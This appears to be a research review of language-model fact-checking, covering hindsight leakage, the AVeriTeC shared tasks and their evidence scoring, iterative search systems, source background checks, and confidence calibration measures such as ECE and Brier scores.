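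Newer models can still misreport a document they have been given. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 test of document summarisation in which even the latest models from four leading AI companies added claims the document didn't support, at rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. These rates don't apply directly to verdicts, because writing a summary gives a model more room for such additions than choosing a label does.

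### Knowing how the story ended

An article without its verdict can still contain hindsight. In April 2020, Facebook began removing posts claiming that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. It stopped in May 2021, when the idea had begun to attract serious attention. A model that judges the claim today can use information published since April 2020, which fact-checkers did not have then. Lu and Setiawan (2026) point out in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* that a model can get this information from later documents or from its training.

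To measure the effect of documents published after a claim, the researchers worked out publication dates for the evidence in AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims and web evidence. Accuracy was 78.2% with only the evidence published before the claim and 84.4% with all the evidence. They attribute about half of the difference to hindsight. The rest arises because they had to leave out many pages they couldn't date, which left some claims with little or no earlier evidence.

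In a test for memorised outcomes, Qwen3-14B judged claims without any evidence, first with the names in each claim visible and then with them hidden. Hiding the names reduced the share of true claims it labelled true from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, because most of the claims were false and the model labelled almost all claims false when the names were hidden.

However, hiding names can make a claim impossible to judge, even with hindsight. The software mislabeled COVID-19 as a person's name, so "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" became a claim that an unnamed country had developed a vaccine to fight an unnamed person. Lu and Setiawan also tested an older model that couldn't have learned the outcomes, and its results moved in the opposite direction, which gives their interpretation some support.

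*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) examined the role of memory by removing the evidence that supported a verdict. Models often gave the same verdict anyway, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that the model used the documents it received.

Limiting a search to pages from before the claim doesn't reliably keep later information out. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) describes a search about North Korean missile tests, limited to pages from before November 2021. The search returned a database first published in 2017, whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023, and a 2016 article with a sidebar about a December 2023 launch.

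### Models from 2026 on new claims

The simplest way to avoid published verdicts is to use claims that nobody has checked yet. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) includes a test on just ten claims from 2025 and 2026. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B each identified most of them as incorrect, but all ten claims were false, so a scorer that called everything incorrect would have got a perfect score.

Lenz, a company that runs a fact-checking service, has published larger tests using claims from its own users. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, May 2026) reported that five leading models did not all give the same verdict on 67% of 1,000 claims when choosing between True, Mostly True, Misleading and False. Two of the five were Gemini 3 Pro with and without search, so the panel was less varied than five different models would be.

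A revised version from August, by Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026), tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, all with web search. It used new claims and five labels (True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False and False), so its results aren't comparable with those from May. The models disagreed on 63% of 997 claims.

| Distance between the two furthest verdicts | Share of claims |
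|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One label, such as True and Mostly True | 40% |
| Two labels, such as True and Mixed | 12% |
| Three labels, such as True and Mostly False | 8% |
| Four labels (True and False) | 3% |

Most of the disagreements were between neighbouring labels, where even careful people might differ. Some models also labelled claims True more often than others. Gemini labelled 60% of the claims True, and Sonar only 32%.

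Lenz has no human labels for these claims, so it measured agreement rather than accuracy. If each claim has exactly one right label, the agreement figures still set an upper limit on the models' average accuracy. All five models agreed on 365 claims, four agreed on 246, three agreed on 274, and at most two agreed on the other 112. Even if the most common verdict was always right, the models gave at most 365 × 5 + 246 × 4 + 274 × 3 + 112 × 2 = 3,855 correct verdicts out of 4,985, or 77%.

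That limit counts Mostly True as an error when the correct label is True. A looser measure counts only verdicts that are off by two or more labels. On 11% of the claims, two models were three or four labels apart, so at least one of them must have been off by two or more, whatever the correct label was.

Published verdicts affected this test much less than they affected DeVerna and colleagues' test. Lenz told four of the five search systems to exclude its website, but Gemini's search didn't allow this. The models cited Lenz's verdict on the claim they were checking in only 10 of about 5,000 answers. However, Lenz selected claims by when users submitted them, and about a sixth were about history, so other websites may have settled some of them long ago.

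Lenz sells an alternative to asking a single chatbot, so it benefits from showing that chatbots disagree. It also reworded users' claims to remove ambiguity and emotional language, which may have made them easier to judge. The models couldn't abstain, and each judged a claim only once, so some of the disagreement may be variation that would also appear if the same model answered twice. Claude Fable 5 gave no valid answer on 145 claims, so Lenz used an older Claude model for those. Lenz is looking into having people label the claims, which would show how far below 77% the models' accuracy is.

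## Investigating a claim in several steps in the AVeriTeC task

A model that searches once and then answers depends on whatever that search returns. Professional fact-checkers work in stages, using what they find in one search to decide what to look for in the next. AVeriTeC (Automated Verification of Textual Claims) is the main test of whether software can do this. It is a collection of real claims that fact-checkers have investigated, with evidence from the web.

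Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, illustrate the collection with a claim that Morgan Griffith, a Republican congressman from Virginia, made in November 2020. It is that the United States "has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years". The evidence takes the form of questions and answers:

| Question | Answer |
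|---|---|
| What were total gross US greenhouse gas emissions in 2007? | 7,371 million metric tons |
| When did emissions drop? | In 2017 they were 6,472.3 million metric tons |
| Did they rise after 2017? | Yes. Carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018, after three years of decline |

### Checking the emissions claim

A checker would start by finding out exactly what Griffith said, and when. The sentence in AVeriTeC is a rewrite meant to make sense on its own. A transcript might show that Griffith named particular years, or was comparing the United States with another country. The date limits which years "previous years" can cover.

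The checker then has to settle what the words mean. "Greenhouse emissions" could refer to carbon dioxide or to all greenhouse gases, and the total could be gross or net of what forests absorb. "Previous years" could mean the last two years or the last fifteen. "Succeeded" may suggest that a policy caused the fall, but a recession can also cut emissions.

The checker next traces each figure to whoever produced it. The national totals come from the Environmental Protection Agency's yearly inventory. The agency revises earlier years when its methods change, so the figures for 2007 and 2017 should come from the same edition. The 3.4% figure covers only carbon dioxide and relies on preliminary data about fuel and electricity, so it doesn't continue the series in the first two answers. Newspaper reports that repeat it don't count as additional estimates.

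A single search could mislead in either direction. A page that compares 2007 with 2017 shows a fall of 12%, and a model that read only this page would probably call the claim true. If the model read only a 2019 news story about sharply rising emissions, it could call the claim false. The checker avoids both mistakes by looking for evidence against its tentative answer.

AVeriTeC labels the claim "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", but this is debatable. Even if all greenhouse gases had risen by 3.4% in 2018, the total would have been about 6,692 million tons, still 9% below 2007. Someone who takes "previous years" to mean the decade or so before the claim could reasonably call the claim true. The questions also go no later than 2018, although Griffith was speaking in late 2020. A good rule is to stop searching when another search is unlikely to change the verdict, and here a search for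 2019 might have changed it.

### How AVeriTeC turns an investigation into data

The original collection has 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. For each one, an annotator picks out the main claim of a fact-checking article and rewrites it so that it makes sense on its own. Another annotator writes questions, answers them from the article and the web, and gives a verdict. A third sees only the questions and answers and also gives a verdict. If the two verdicts match, the organisers treat the evidence as sufficient. If they don't, two more people repeat the work, and the organisers drop the claim if those two disagree as well.

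This is a sensible way to ensure that the evidence supports the label, but it removes some claims on which people disagree after reading the same evidence. A scorer of web pages would have to handle those claims too.

The four labels are supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The last label applies when sources disagree about a fact, or when a claim is accurate for the years the speaker chose but misleading about the rest. The emissions claim is the second kind, since a fall up to 2017 is compatible with a rise in 2018. More research might resolve a disagreement between sources, but a selective claim would remain misleading, so a reader would want to know which case applies.

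*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test of how much good questions help a search. For the same 20 claims, searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for 6, searching with a model's questions found it for 9, and searching with the annotators' questions found it for 16. The annotators had an advantage because they had read the fact-checking article before writing their questions. Still, most of what the first search missed was on the web, and better questions would have found it.

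### Why a correct verdict isn't enough

About 64% of the claims in the 2024 test were false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have got that share of the verdicts right, slightly more than the winning team's score of 63%. AVeriTeC avoids rewarding this strategy by counting a verdict only if the system also submits adequate evidence, judged by comparison with the annotators' evidence.

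At first, in 2024, the comparison measured overlap in wording, and its scores had almost no correlation (0.005) with human ratings of how much of the reference evidence a system had found. One system scored highly for evidence whose numbers contradicted the annotators', because the sentences were similar. Submitting the same question several times could also raise a score slightly.

In 2025 the organisers replaced word overlap with a language model that splits the annotators' evidence into single facts and counts how many of them the system's evidence supports. The correlation with human ratings rose to about 0.40. The system's evidence has to support more than half of the facts to count as adequate.

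Suppose each of the three answers about emissions is one fact. A system that finds the totals for 2007 and 2017 but misses the rise in 2018 covers two of the three, which is enough for its verdict to count. If it then guesses "conflicting evidence", it gets full credit without finding the conflict. A system that finds only the rise gets no credit, whatever its verdict. The score is useful for comparing systems on many claims, but it doesn't show that the evidence behind any one verdict was sufficient.

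### The shared tasks of 2024, 2025 and 2026

AVeriTeC is a yearly competition, or shared task. The organisers supply a collection of web pages for each claim so that teams don't have to pay for a search engine. The 2026 edition moved to claims that combine text with images, such as an old photograph with a new caption. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules and results.

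| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the test | 2,215 | 1,000 | 352, with images |
| Models allowed | Any | Open-weight, on a single graphics processor | Any |
| Evidence allowed | Supplied pages or web search | Supplied pages | Supplied pages or web search |
| Evidence needed for credit | Word overlap of at least 0.25 | More than half of the reference facts | About a third of the reference evidence |
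| Teams in the final test | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| Claims labelled refuted | 64% | 72% | 78% |
| Organisers' own simple system | 11% | 20% | 11% |
| Winning score | 63% | 33% | 55% |

The 2025 systems also had to average no more than a minute per claim. The organisers wanted systems that other researchers could reproduce and that fact-checking organisations could afford.

The new way of scoring evidence seems to explain much of the fall from 63% to 33%, so the fall doesn't mean that systems got worse. The 2024 winner used GPT-4o, and the 2025 winner used Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model that anyone can download. But when the organisers put GPT-4o into the 2025 winner's system, the score fell to 27%. Nobody had adapted the system to GPT-4o, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4o is the worse model. The 2026 winner used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all of these models now have stronger successors.

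The 2024 test also had a leak. An error with date formats let articles published after the claim into the supplied pages for some of the newer claims, including fact-checks of the claims themselves. The winner scored 64% on the affected part of the test and 61% on the rest. At least one team that used Google instead of the supplied pages also did better on the affected part, so those claims may simply have been easier.

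### Claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence

The winners' scores for each label show a weakness that the totals hide.

| Label | 2024 winner | 2025 winner | 2026 winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 64% | 18% | 65% |
| Refuted | 73% | 40% | 57% |
| Not enough evidence | 12% | 10% | 0% |
| Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | 19% | 6% | 29% |

The 2026 figures for the last two labels are uncertain because the 29% is only two claims out of seven and the 0% is based on about 21. But the pattern is much the same every year. In 2025, no team scored above 10% on either label.

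A lack of good documents can't be the whole explanation. In 2024 and 2025, the organisers had people read the evidence that the systems had found and choose a label. The systems had answered "supported" or "refuted" in about 70% of the cases where people judged the same evidence insufficient.

The competition also gives teams little reason to fix this. The two difficult labels made up less than 6% of the claims in 2025, so a team that never used them could lose at most six points. In 2024, the team Papelo prevented its system from choosing either label because the model chose them too often. That makes sense in a competition, but on the web such a scorer would label every claim supported or refuted, even when the evidence was insufficient. Fact-checkers tend to publish on claims they can settle, so insufficient evidence is probably more common among the claims people encounter than among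 those in AVeriTeC.

Cao and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that found models reason considerably worse when the documents they are given conflict. This is difficult partly because documents can conflict for different reasons. One may be wrong, one may be older, or the two may define a term differently. If one report puts a city's population at 500,000 and another at 900,000, the second may include the suburbs. Averaging the two would give a figure that is correct under neither definition, and choosing the more reputable publisher's figure would leave the difference unexplained. A more useful next step is to search for how each report defined the city.

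### Deciding whether to search again

An iterative checker makes that next step part of its design. FIRE, a system from 2024, decides after each search whether to answer or search again. The basic procedure is a loop:

1. The model reads the claim and all the evidence so far.
2. If it is confident enough, it gives a verdict and stops.
3. Otherwise it writes a new query, and the program adds the results to the evidence.
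4. The loop repeats until the model gives a verdict or reaches a limit on searches.

Letting the model stop once it reaches high confidence saves searches on easy claims. Suppose 60% of claims need one search, 25% need two and 15% need five. The average is 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.85 searches per claim, compared with 5 for a checker that always runs the maximum. This can go wrong at the second step, because a model that reaches high confidence after seeing the emissions totals for 2007 and 2017 will stop without checking 2018.

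FZIGOT, a team in the 2025 task, built a checker of this type. It writes several questions, removes near-duplicates, answers the rest and gives a verdict. If the verdict is "not enough evidence", it writes more questions, up to a fixed number of rounds. This rule helps when the first searches find nothing useful, but not when the evidence they find is convincing yet incomplete.

FZIGOT's questions were the closest to the annotators' own. The system took 18.5 seconds per claim and came fourth, with a score of 24%. The winner, CTU AIC, scored 33%. It searched the supplied pages once, using the claim itself as the query. It ran its model without the compression that the other teams used to save time and memory, which made it the slowest system, at 54 seconds per claim.

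The supplied pages make it hard to tell whether this result really counts against investigating in steps. The organisers collected these pages using the annotators' questions and answers, and added the annotators' own evidence, so a single search of the collection benefits from an investigation that people had already carried out. On the open web, searching for the claim alone found complete evidence for only 6 of the 20 claims.

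The other results also don't settle whether searching in several rounds helps. In 2024, three teams reported that it did. The 2026 winner, HUMANE, also wrote its questions in rounds, but the runner-up wrote them all at once and got only about three fewer of the 352 claims right. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Drchal, 2026) describes the third-placed system, which scored 35% with one model query per claim and one reverse image search per picture. These systems also differ in their models and search methods, and no team compared the two ways of asking questions while keeping everything else the same. A proper test would give one model the same search engine and the same number of pages whether it wrote its questions in rounds or all at once.

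Huang and colleagues' test of the research agent DeepFact-Eval provides better evidence for longer investigations. The agent was far more accurate than SAFE with the same model, though the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from reading whole documents and how much from searching more often.

Other agents try to track how claims depend on one another. In *Plato's Cave*, Kunzler Maldaner, Valle and colleagues describe a system that splits a research paper into hypotheses, evidence, results and conclusions, and sends an agent to check each part on the web. If a part gets a low score, the system lowers its confidence in everything that depends on that part. The same idea would suit many web pages. For example, if an article infers a cover-up from a fake document, checking its other claims one by one would not show that the inference has lost its support. In a pilot on 104 papers,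 the system's scores agreed only moderately with rough labels assigned beforehand, so the idea still needs a more convincing test.

### Three searches and nine pages

Factually, a website that publishes automated fact-checks, is an example of a checker that can stop searching too soon. It has a language model write search queries for a user's question, runs up to three searches, and passes the top nine pages to language models that write the article.

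In autumn 2025, Factually published two articles about whether immigration agents in the Chicago area had shot a pastor with pepper balls. In both, it told readers that the available reports didn't support the story. But news outlets had covered it widely in early October, and Fox News had published an article about a video of a federal agent shooting the pastor in the head with a pepper ball. An official at the Department of Homeland Security had also posted about it.

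Factually did mention in its articles that they relied only on the materials provided, but this is a poor excuse because it had chosen those materials. It had found only that nine pages didn't mention the shooting, and nine pages are a tiny part of the news. It should have labeled the claim "not enough evidence" and searched again with different words, such as the name of the suburb or "video".

The two bad Factually articles show that an article can have citations and a careful tone and still rest on a bad search. Two articles are too few to estimate how often Factually is wrong. Readers who see a long article with numbered sources will naturally assume that someone looked hard for the evidence.

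### Althea and its ten claims

Althea (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026), a system from the National University of Singapore, divides the investigation into four parts that a user can open separately. One looks up the source's type, political leaning and record of factual reporting, and another finds existing fact-checks. A third breaks the claim into smaller questions and searches for evidence on each. The last collects the strongest arguments on both sides. Althea then uses OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to combine the results into a verdict.

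Althea merges AVeriTeC's labels for conflicting and insufficient evidence, which leaves three labels. Its macro F1 on AVeriTeC claims was 0.57, compared with 0.53 for SynApSe, a system from the 2024 shared task. Both systems scored very low on the merged label, with an F1 of 0.23 for Althea and 0.14 for SynApSe. These figures measure only the verdicts, so they aren't comparable with the shared-task scores.

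Churina and colleagues also gave ten claims to Althea and four general tools.

| Tool | Correct verdicts out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Althea | 10 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 10 |
| Google AI Mode | 9 |
| Perplexity | 8 |
| Google Search | 8 |

Ten claims are too few to rank these tools. A tool with 85% accuracy on such claims would get all ten right about one time in five. If Althea and Perplexity were equally accurate and made two mistakes between them, both mistakes would fall on the same tool 47% of the time by chance.

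The claims were also easier to check because professional fact-checkers had already published verdicts on nearly all of them, and Althea has a component for finding such verdicts. Two of the ten claims had mixed evidence. According to Churina and colleagues, every tool reduced these to true or false, yet most of the answers still counted as correct. The comparison therefore provides very little evidence about how the tools handle new or difficult claims.

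The individual answers are more informative than the totals. One claim was that the Obamas had sold a house on Martha's Vineyard to the businessman Les Wexner. Althea found that they had only rented the house, and that its owners, Norman and Elena Foster, had sold it. Perplexity ended its answer by saying that the Obamas hadn't sold the house, but at the top, where most people would look, it wrongly called the claim "mostly true with some clarification."

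A larger experiment with 961 Americans tested whether Althea helps people judge claims. One group used Althea to explore the evidence, a second read its summary with a suggested verdict, a third searched the web on their own, and a fourth read unrelated news.

| Group | Correct straight after the task | Correct on new claims ten days later, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Explored evidence with Althea | 84% | 59% |
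| Read Althea's summary | 84% | 61% |
| Searched on their own | 73% | 77% |
| Read unrelated news | 59% | 61% |

Althea clearly helped people while they were using it. Ten days later, on new claims, its users did no better than people who had read unrelated news. People who had searched on their own did much better, but this result is less certain because Churina and colleagues recruited that group separately, and only 46% of its members returned for the second test, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. Under a pessimistic assumption about who dropped out, the group's advantage shrinks and is no longer statistically significant.

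### Judging the documents themselves

Finding documents helps a fact-checking system little if it treats all of them as reliable. Historians and journalists practise source criticism: they ask who produced a document, what they could have known, and what they might want readers to believe. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, argues that models need this skill too. In an early trial, a popular chatbot denied a war crime after reading Syrian state news.

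Schlichtkrull proposes a media background check, a short text about a publisher's owners, funding, purpose, known biases and past errors. It gives reasons to trust or doubt the publisher that can matter for one claim and not for another, which a single source rating can't express. For example, a government-owned newspaper may be a poor source on that government's conduct in a war but a good one on football scores.

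The checks were hard for the models to write. Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 of them from Media Bias/Fact Check and tested whether GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3 8B could reproduce their facts. Without search, GPT-3.5 recovered 23% of the facts and Llama 3 8B recovered 24%. With Google search, they recovered 26% and 25%. The measure is imperfect, since the original checks scored only 84% when compared with themselves. Even so, the models missed most of what the human writers had found, especially the names of owners and editors. Both models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

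Even these incomplete checks changed a stronger model's answers. Schlichtkrull took ten questions on which two documents from the first page of Google results disagreed. GPT-4 Turbo answered each question from one document at a time, with and without a background check on the document's publisher, which gave 20 pairs of answers. Eleven researchers compared each pair. They preferred the answer written with the check 165 times and the one without it 26 times, and had no preference 29 times. They also rated the answers with checks as less misleading, at 1.6 versus 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5.

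This is good evidence that a model doesn't automatically apply what it could find out about a source. It is weaker evidence that the answers became more accurate, because the researchers said which answers they preferred and didn't grade them against known facts. They were much more evenly split on which answer gave a better understanding of the topic, choosing the answers with checks 69 times and those without 56 times.

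Background checks on publishers are circular, as Schlichtkrull acknowledges, because the information about one publisher comes from others that may also need checking. In practice, a checker has to start from some sources it already trusts, and it should tell readers which ones. A good background check also doesn't show that two reports are independent. Two excellent newspapers may have taken a figure from the same press release, and the only way to find out is to check where each one got it.

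### Evidence that a web model can't reach

Some evidence is online but hard for a program to read. In the 2025 task, the organisers collected an average of 1,019 web addresses per claim and got usable text from only 593. Papelo found that, for 297 of 500 claims in an earlier set, the organisers' program had failed to read at least one of the documents the annotators had used. Primary sources are often the hardest to read, since official statistics tend to come as PDFs or tables. Better tools solve part of the problem. Dunamu-ml, the 2024 team that found the best evidence, added a way to read PDFs and video transcripts. In 2026, HUMANE used an automated browser and got 24% more text about the written part of the claims.

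Other evidence isn't online at all. For 38% of the newer claims in the 2024 test and 30% of those in 2025, the original fact-checkers had consulted an expert. Annotators could still label these claims from written evidence, so the consultation wasn't always essential. But because AVeriTeC's evidence comes from the web, it doesn't show how models would do on claims that can't be settled without an expert.

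Several of the steps in the emissions example can run into this limit. If no transcript exists, a fact-checker may have to call the congressman's office to get Griffith's exact words, and the office is also the best place to ask which years the claim was about. Checking a local claim may require an inspection report that a council hasn't published, a request under a freedom-of-information law, or a visit to the site. An agent with an email account could send some of these requests, but would have to wait days or weeks for a reply, and some people will only talk to a reporter they know.

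These are limits on access rather than reasoning. Once a reporter has the inspection report, a model can compare it with the claim as easily as it compares a web page. Until then, the model is most useful if it abstains and names the record that would settle the question.

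## Matching confidence to accuracy in claim verdicts

A scorer can only abstain at the right time if it has a good estimate of how likely its verdict is to be right. That estimate is its confidence, and a scorer is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Confidence is a probability, so 80% doesn't mean the claim is four-fifths true.

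### Calibration measured on ten verdicts

Suppose a scorer labels ten claims true or false. It states 90% confidence in five of its verdicts and 60% in the other five.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts that were right | Gap | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 of 5 (80%) | 10 points | 4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² = 0.85 |
| 60% | 2 of 5 (40%) | 20 points | 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6² = 1.40 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group. Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.15. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each verdict's confidence and its outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Here it is (0.85 + 1.40) ÷ 10, or 0.225. Lower is better for both measures.

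The next table compares this scorer with three others on the same ten claims, half of which are true.

| Scorer | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer above | 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| Always answers "true" with 50% confidence | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gets eight right, always with 99% confidence | 80% | 0.19 | 0.196 |
| Gets eight right, always with 80% confidence | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |

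The scorer that always answers "true" is perfectly calibrated, but it can't separate true claims from false ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the general rule that any scorer whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, even though it assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers. The scorer with 99% confidence has the worst ECE of the four, but its verdicts are far more useful. Lowering its confidence to 80% would fix its calibration but wouldn't help anyone find the two errors.

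Confidence scores can have low calibration error and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, adjusted the confidence of Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions with Platt scaling, which uses labelled examples to convert raw scores into probabilities. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell to an excellent 0.013, but the Brier score was 0.249, and a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one only 49.5% of the time, about the same as chance.

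A published ECE can be high even for an ideal scorer if the sample is small. Five verdicts given at 90% confidence can't be exactly 90% right, so the gap for that group is at least 10 points. Overconfidence alone can't raise ECE above the error rate, because confidence can't exceed 100%. A scorer that is right 90% of the time and always reports 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.10. If a scorer with the same accuracy has a higher ECE, its confidence must have been too low in some groups.

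### Getting a confidence from a model

Before writing each token (a word or part of one), a language model assigns a probability to every token it could choose. A program that asks the model whether a claim is "True" or "False" can use the probabilities of those two words as a confidence score. This works less well for longer answers, because the same answer can be worded in many ways and the probability is split among them. Some companies also don't give users access to these probabilities.

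Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage works with any chatbot, but the percentages tend to be too high and can be too similar to help identify which verdicts are wrong. Another method is to ask the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence. If eight of ten answers are "false", the confidence in that verdict is 80%. This takes ten times as much compute as asking once, and a mistake that the model makes every time gets a confidence of 100%.

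The other option is to train a separate estimator to predict when the model will be right, using questions with known answers. These questions should resemble the claims the estimator will be used on.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested several of these methods early on, using Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. When the models chose between lettered options, the largest model's probabilities matched its accuracy well. Replacing an option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration considerably worse. For open questions, the model wrote an answer and then gave the probability that the answer was true. These estimates improved when the prompt also included several other answers the model had generated.

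Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. A model trained on trivia could partly predict its success at arithmetic and programming, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on those tasks. A scorer calibrated on political claims may also be poorly calibrated on medical ones. Encouragingly, the predicted probability rose when the model received a document relevant to the question.

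A reasoning model can give its confidence before or after it reasons. *CALIBER* (2026) treats the earlier estimate as the chance that the model can solve the problem, and the later one as the chance that a particular answer is right. A truthfulness scorer could use the earlier estimate to help decide whether to search, and the later one to help decide whether to publish the verdict.

### Searching only when confidence is low

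Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, built a checker that uses confidence to decide whether and how to search. One of the two signals it combines is certainty, the difference between the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False". If the model gives "False" 0.95 and "True" 0.05, certainty is 0.90.

To measure consistency, the checker prompts the model to explain why the claim is true and, separately, why it is false. Another model then estimates how strongly the explanations contradict each other, and consistency is 1 minus that estimate. For the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the correct answer should mention Canberra in both explanations, even when prompted to assume that the claim is true.

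The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two signals, certainty and consistency, so it is low if either one is low. With a certainty of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.2, it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.33. The checker uses the separate signals to choose what to do next.

| Certainty | Consistency | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Answer from memory |
| High | Low | Search for the point on which the explanations conflict |
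| Low | High | Work out what information is missing and search for it |
| Low | Low | Search in several rounds |

Wang and colleagues compared the combined confidence with the percentages that models stated. The combined confidence reduced ECE from 0.235 to 0.129 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims, and from 0.394 to 0.208 for GPT-4o mini on claims that require several documents. These are large improvements, but confidence still differs from accuracy by an average of 13 to 21 points, which is too much for the scores to be shown to readers as probabilities.

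Some of the improvement may come simply from lower numbers. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time when it gives "False" a probability of 0.8. Its certainty is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is 20 points below its accuracy. Lowering the numbers this way would help any overconfident model, whether or not the signal identified its mistakes. The consistency measure is also flawed. A model that argues for both sides as instructed will contradict itself even if it could answer correctly, while two vague explanations may not conflict at all.

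The verdicts are better evidence that the method works. The table compares F1 scores with GPT-4o for the new checker and FIRE, which uses the model's stated confidence to decide when to stop searching.

| Claims | FIRE, true claims | New checker, true claims | FIRE, false claims | New checker, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific (SciFact) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| World knowledge (FELM-WK) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
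| Needing several documents (HoVer) | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The new confidence signal also did better in a comparison where both checkers used the same search tool and differed only in that signal. The gain may shrink as models improve. On world-knowledge claims, the F1 for false claims rose from 0.23 to 0.66 with GPT-3.5 but only from 0.65 to 0.68 with the newer GPT-4.1.

Answering from memory when a model's certainty and consistency are both high saves searches, but both may also be high for a falsehood the model learned in training or a fact that has since changed. The checker would then never retrieve the evidence that could correct the error.

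### Confidence in each claim

A single confidence score for a whole page, like a single truth score, doesn't show a reader which sentence to doubt. Abbasli and colleagues therefore assigned a confidence to each claim in a model's answer. Their program splits the answer into claims of at most 15 words. It then combines how often each claim appears in repeated answers to the same question with how confident the model is when it checks the claim. If a claim appears in 8 of 10 answers and the model's check gives 0.6, weighting the two equally gives a confidence of 0.7.

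One study tested six models on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and questions that target common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). GPT-4o's expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, depended heavily on the questions.

| Source of GPT-4o's confidence | ECE on TriviaQA | ECE on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim method | 0.006 | 0.412 |
| Likelihood of the whole answer, rescaled | 0.096 | 0.118 |
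| Cross-examination by a language model | 0.171 | 0.112 |

The claim-by-claim method's ECE of 0.006 is less impressive than it looks. Its Brier score was 0.208, while the unadjusted likelihood of the whole answer had a better Brier score, 0.163, despite a worse ECE of 0.090. The comparison is rough because one method scores claims and the other scores whole answers.

Most of GPT-4o's 0.412 calibration error on TruthfulQA must come from confidence that was too low, although Abbasli and colleagues blame it on the model confidently repeating misconceptions. They also report the error rate averaged over all confidence cutoffs, from only the most confident verdicts to the full set, and it was only 0.002. With an average that low, the overall error rate could not have been much above 7%, even if every error had come with the lowest confidence. Overconfidence could therefore explain at most about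 0.07 of the 0.412.

The two ECE figures for the claim-by-claim method also rely on different signals. All the weight went to agreement across repeated answers on TriviaQA, and to the model's own check on TruthfulQA. The gap between the figures may therefore come as much from the signal as from the questions. Abbasli and colleagues' advice to use outside evidence for misconceptions is still sensible, since a model that has learned a misconception may repeat it in every answer and mark it correct in every check.

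### The effect of search and reasoning on calibration

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports that models were worse at judging whether their answers were right after searching the web. In a version of the paper with tests from August 2026, four models answered 783 factual questions with and without web search and stated their confidence each time.

| Model | Accuracy without and with search | ECE without and with search | Most that overconfidence could contribute with search |
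|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76%, 91% | 0.10, 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73%, 87% | 0.08, 0.21 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 mini | 52%, 85% | 0.10, 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41%, 75% | 0.14, 0.26 | 0.25 |

Kale concludes that search makes models overconfident, but overconfidence can't explain the whole ECE for any of the four models, as the last column (the error rate with search) shows. The study's accuracy figures also conflict. GPT-5's 91% accuracy with search implies about 73 wrong answers, whereas another table lists 131. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the result is little more than a reason to test calibration again after adding search.

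A smaller test suggests the opposite. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 95 claims and found an ECE of 0.022 without tools and 0.010 with web search. The model got 92 claims right without search and 93 with it, a difference too small to show that search improves calibration.

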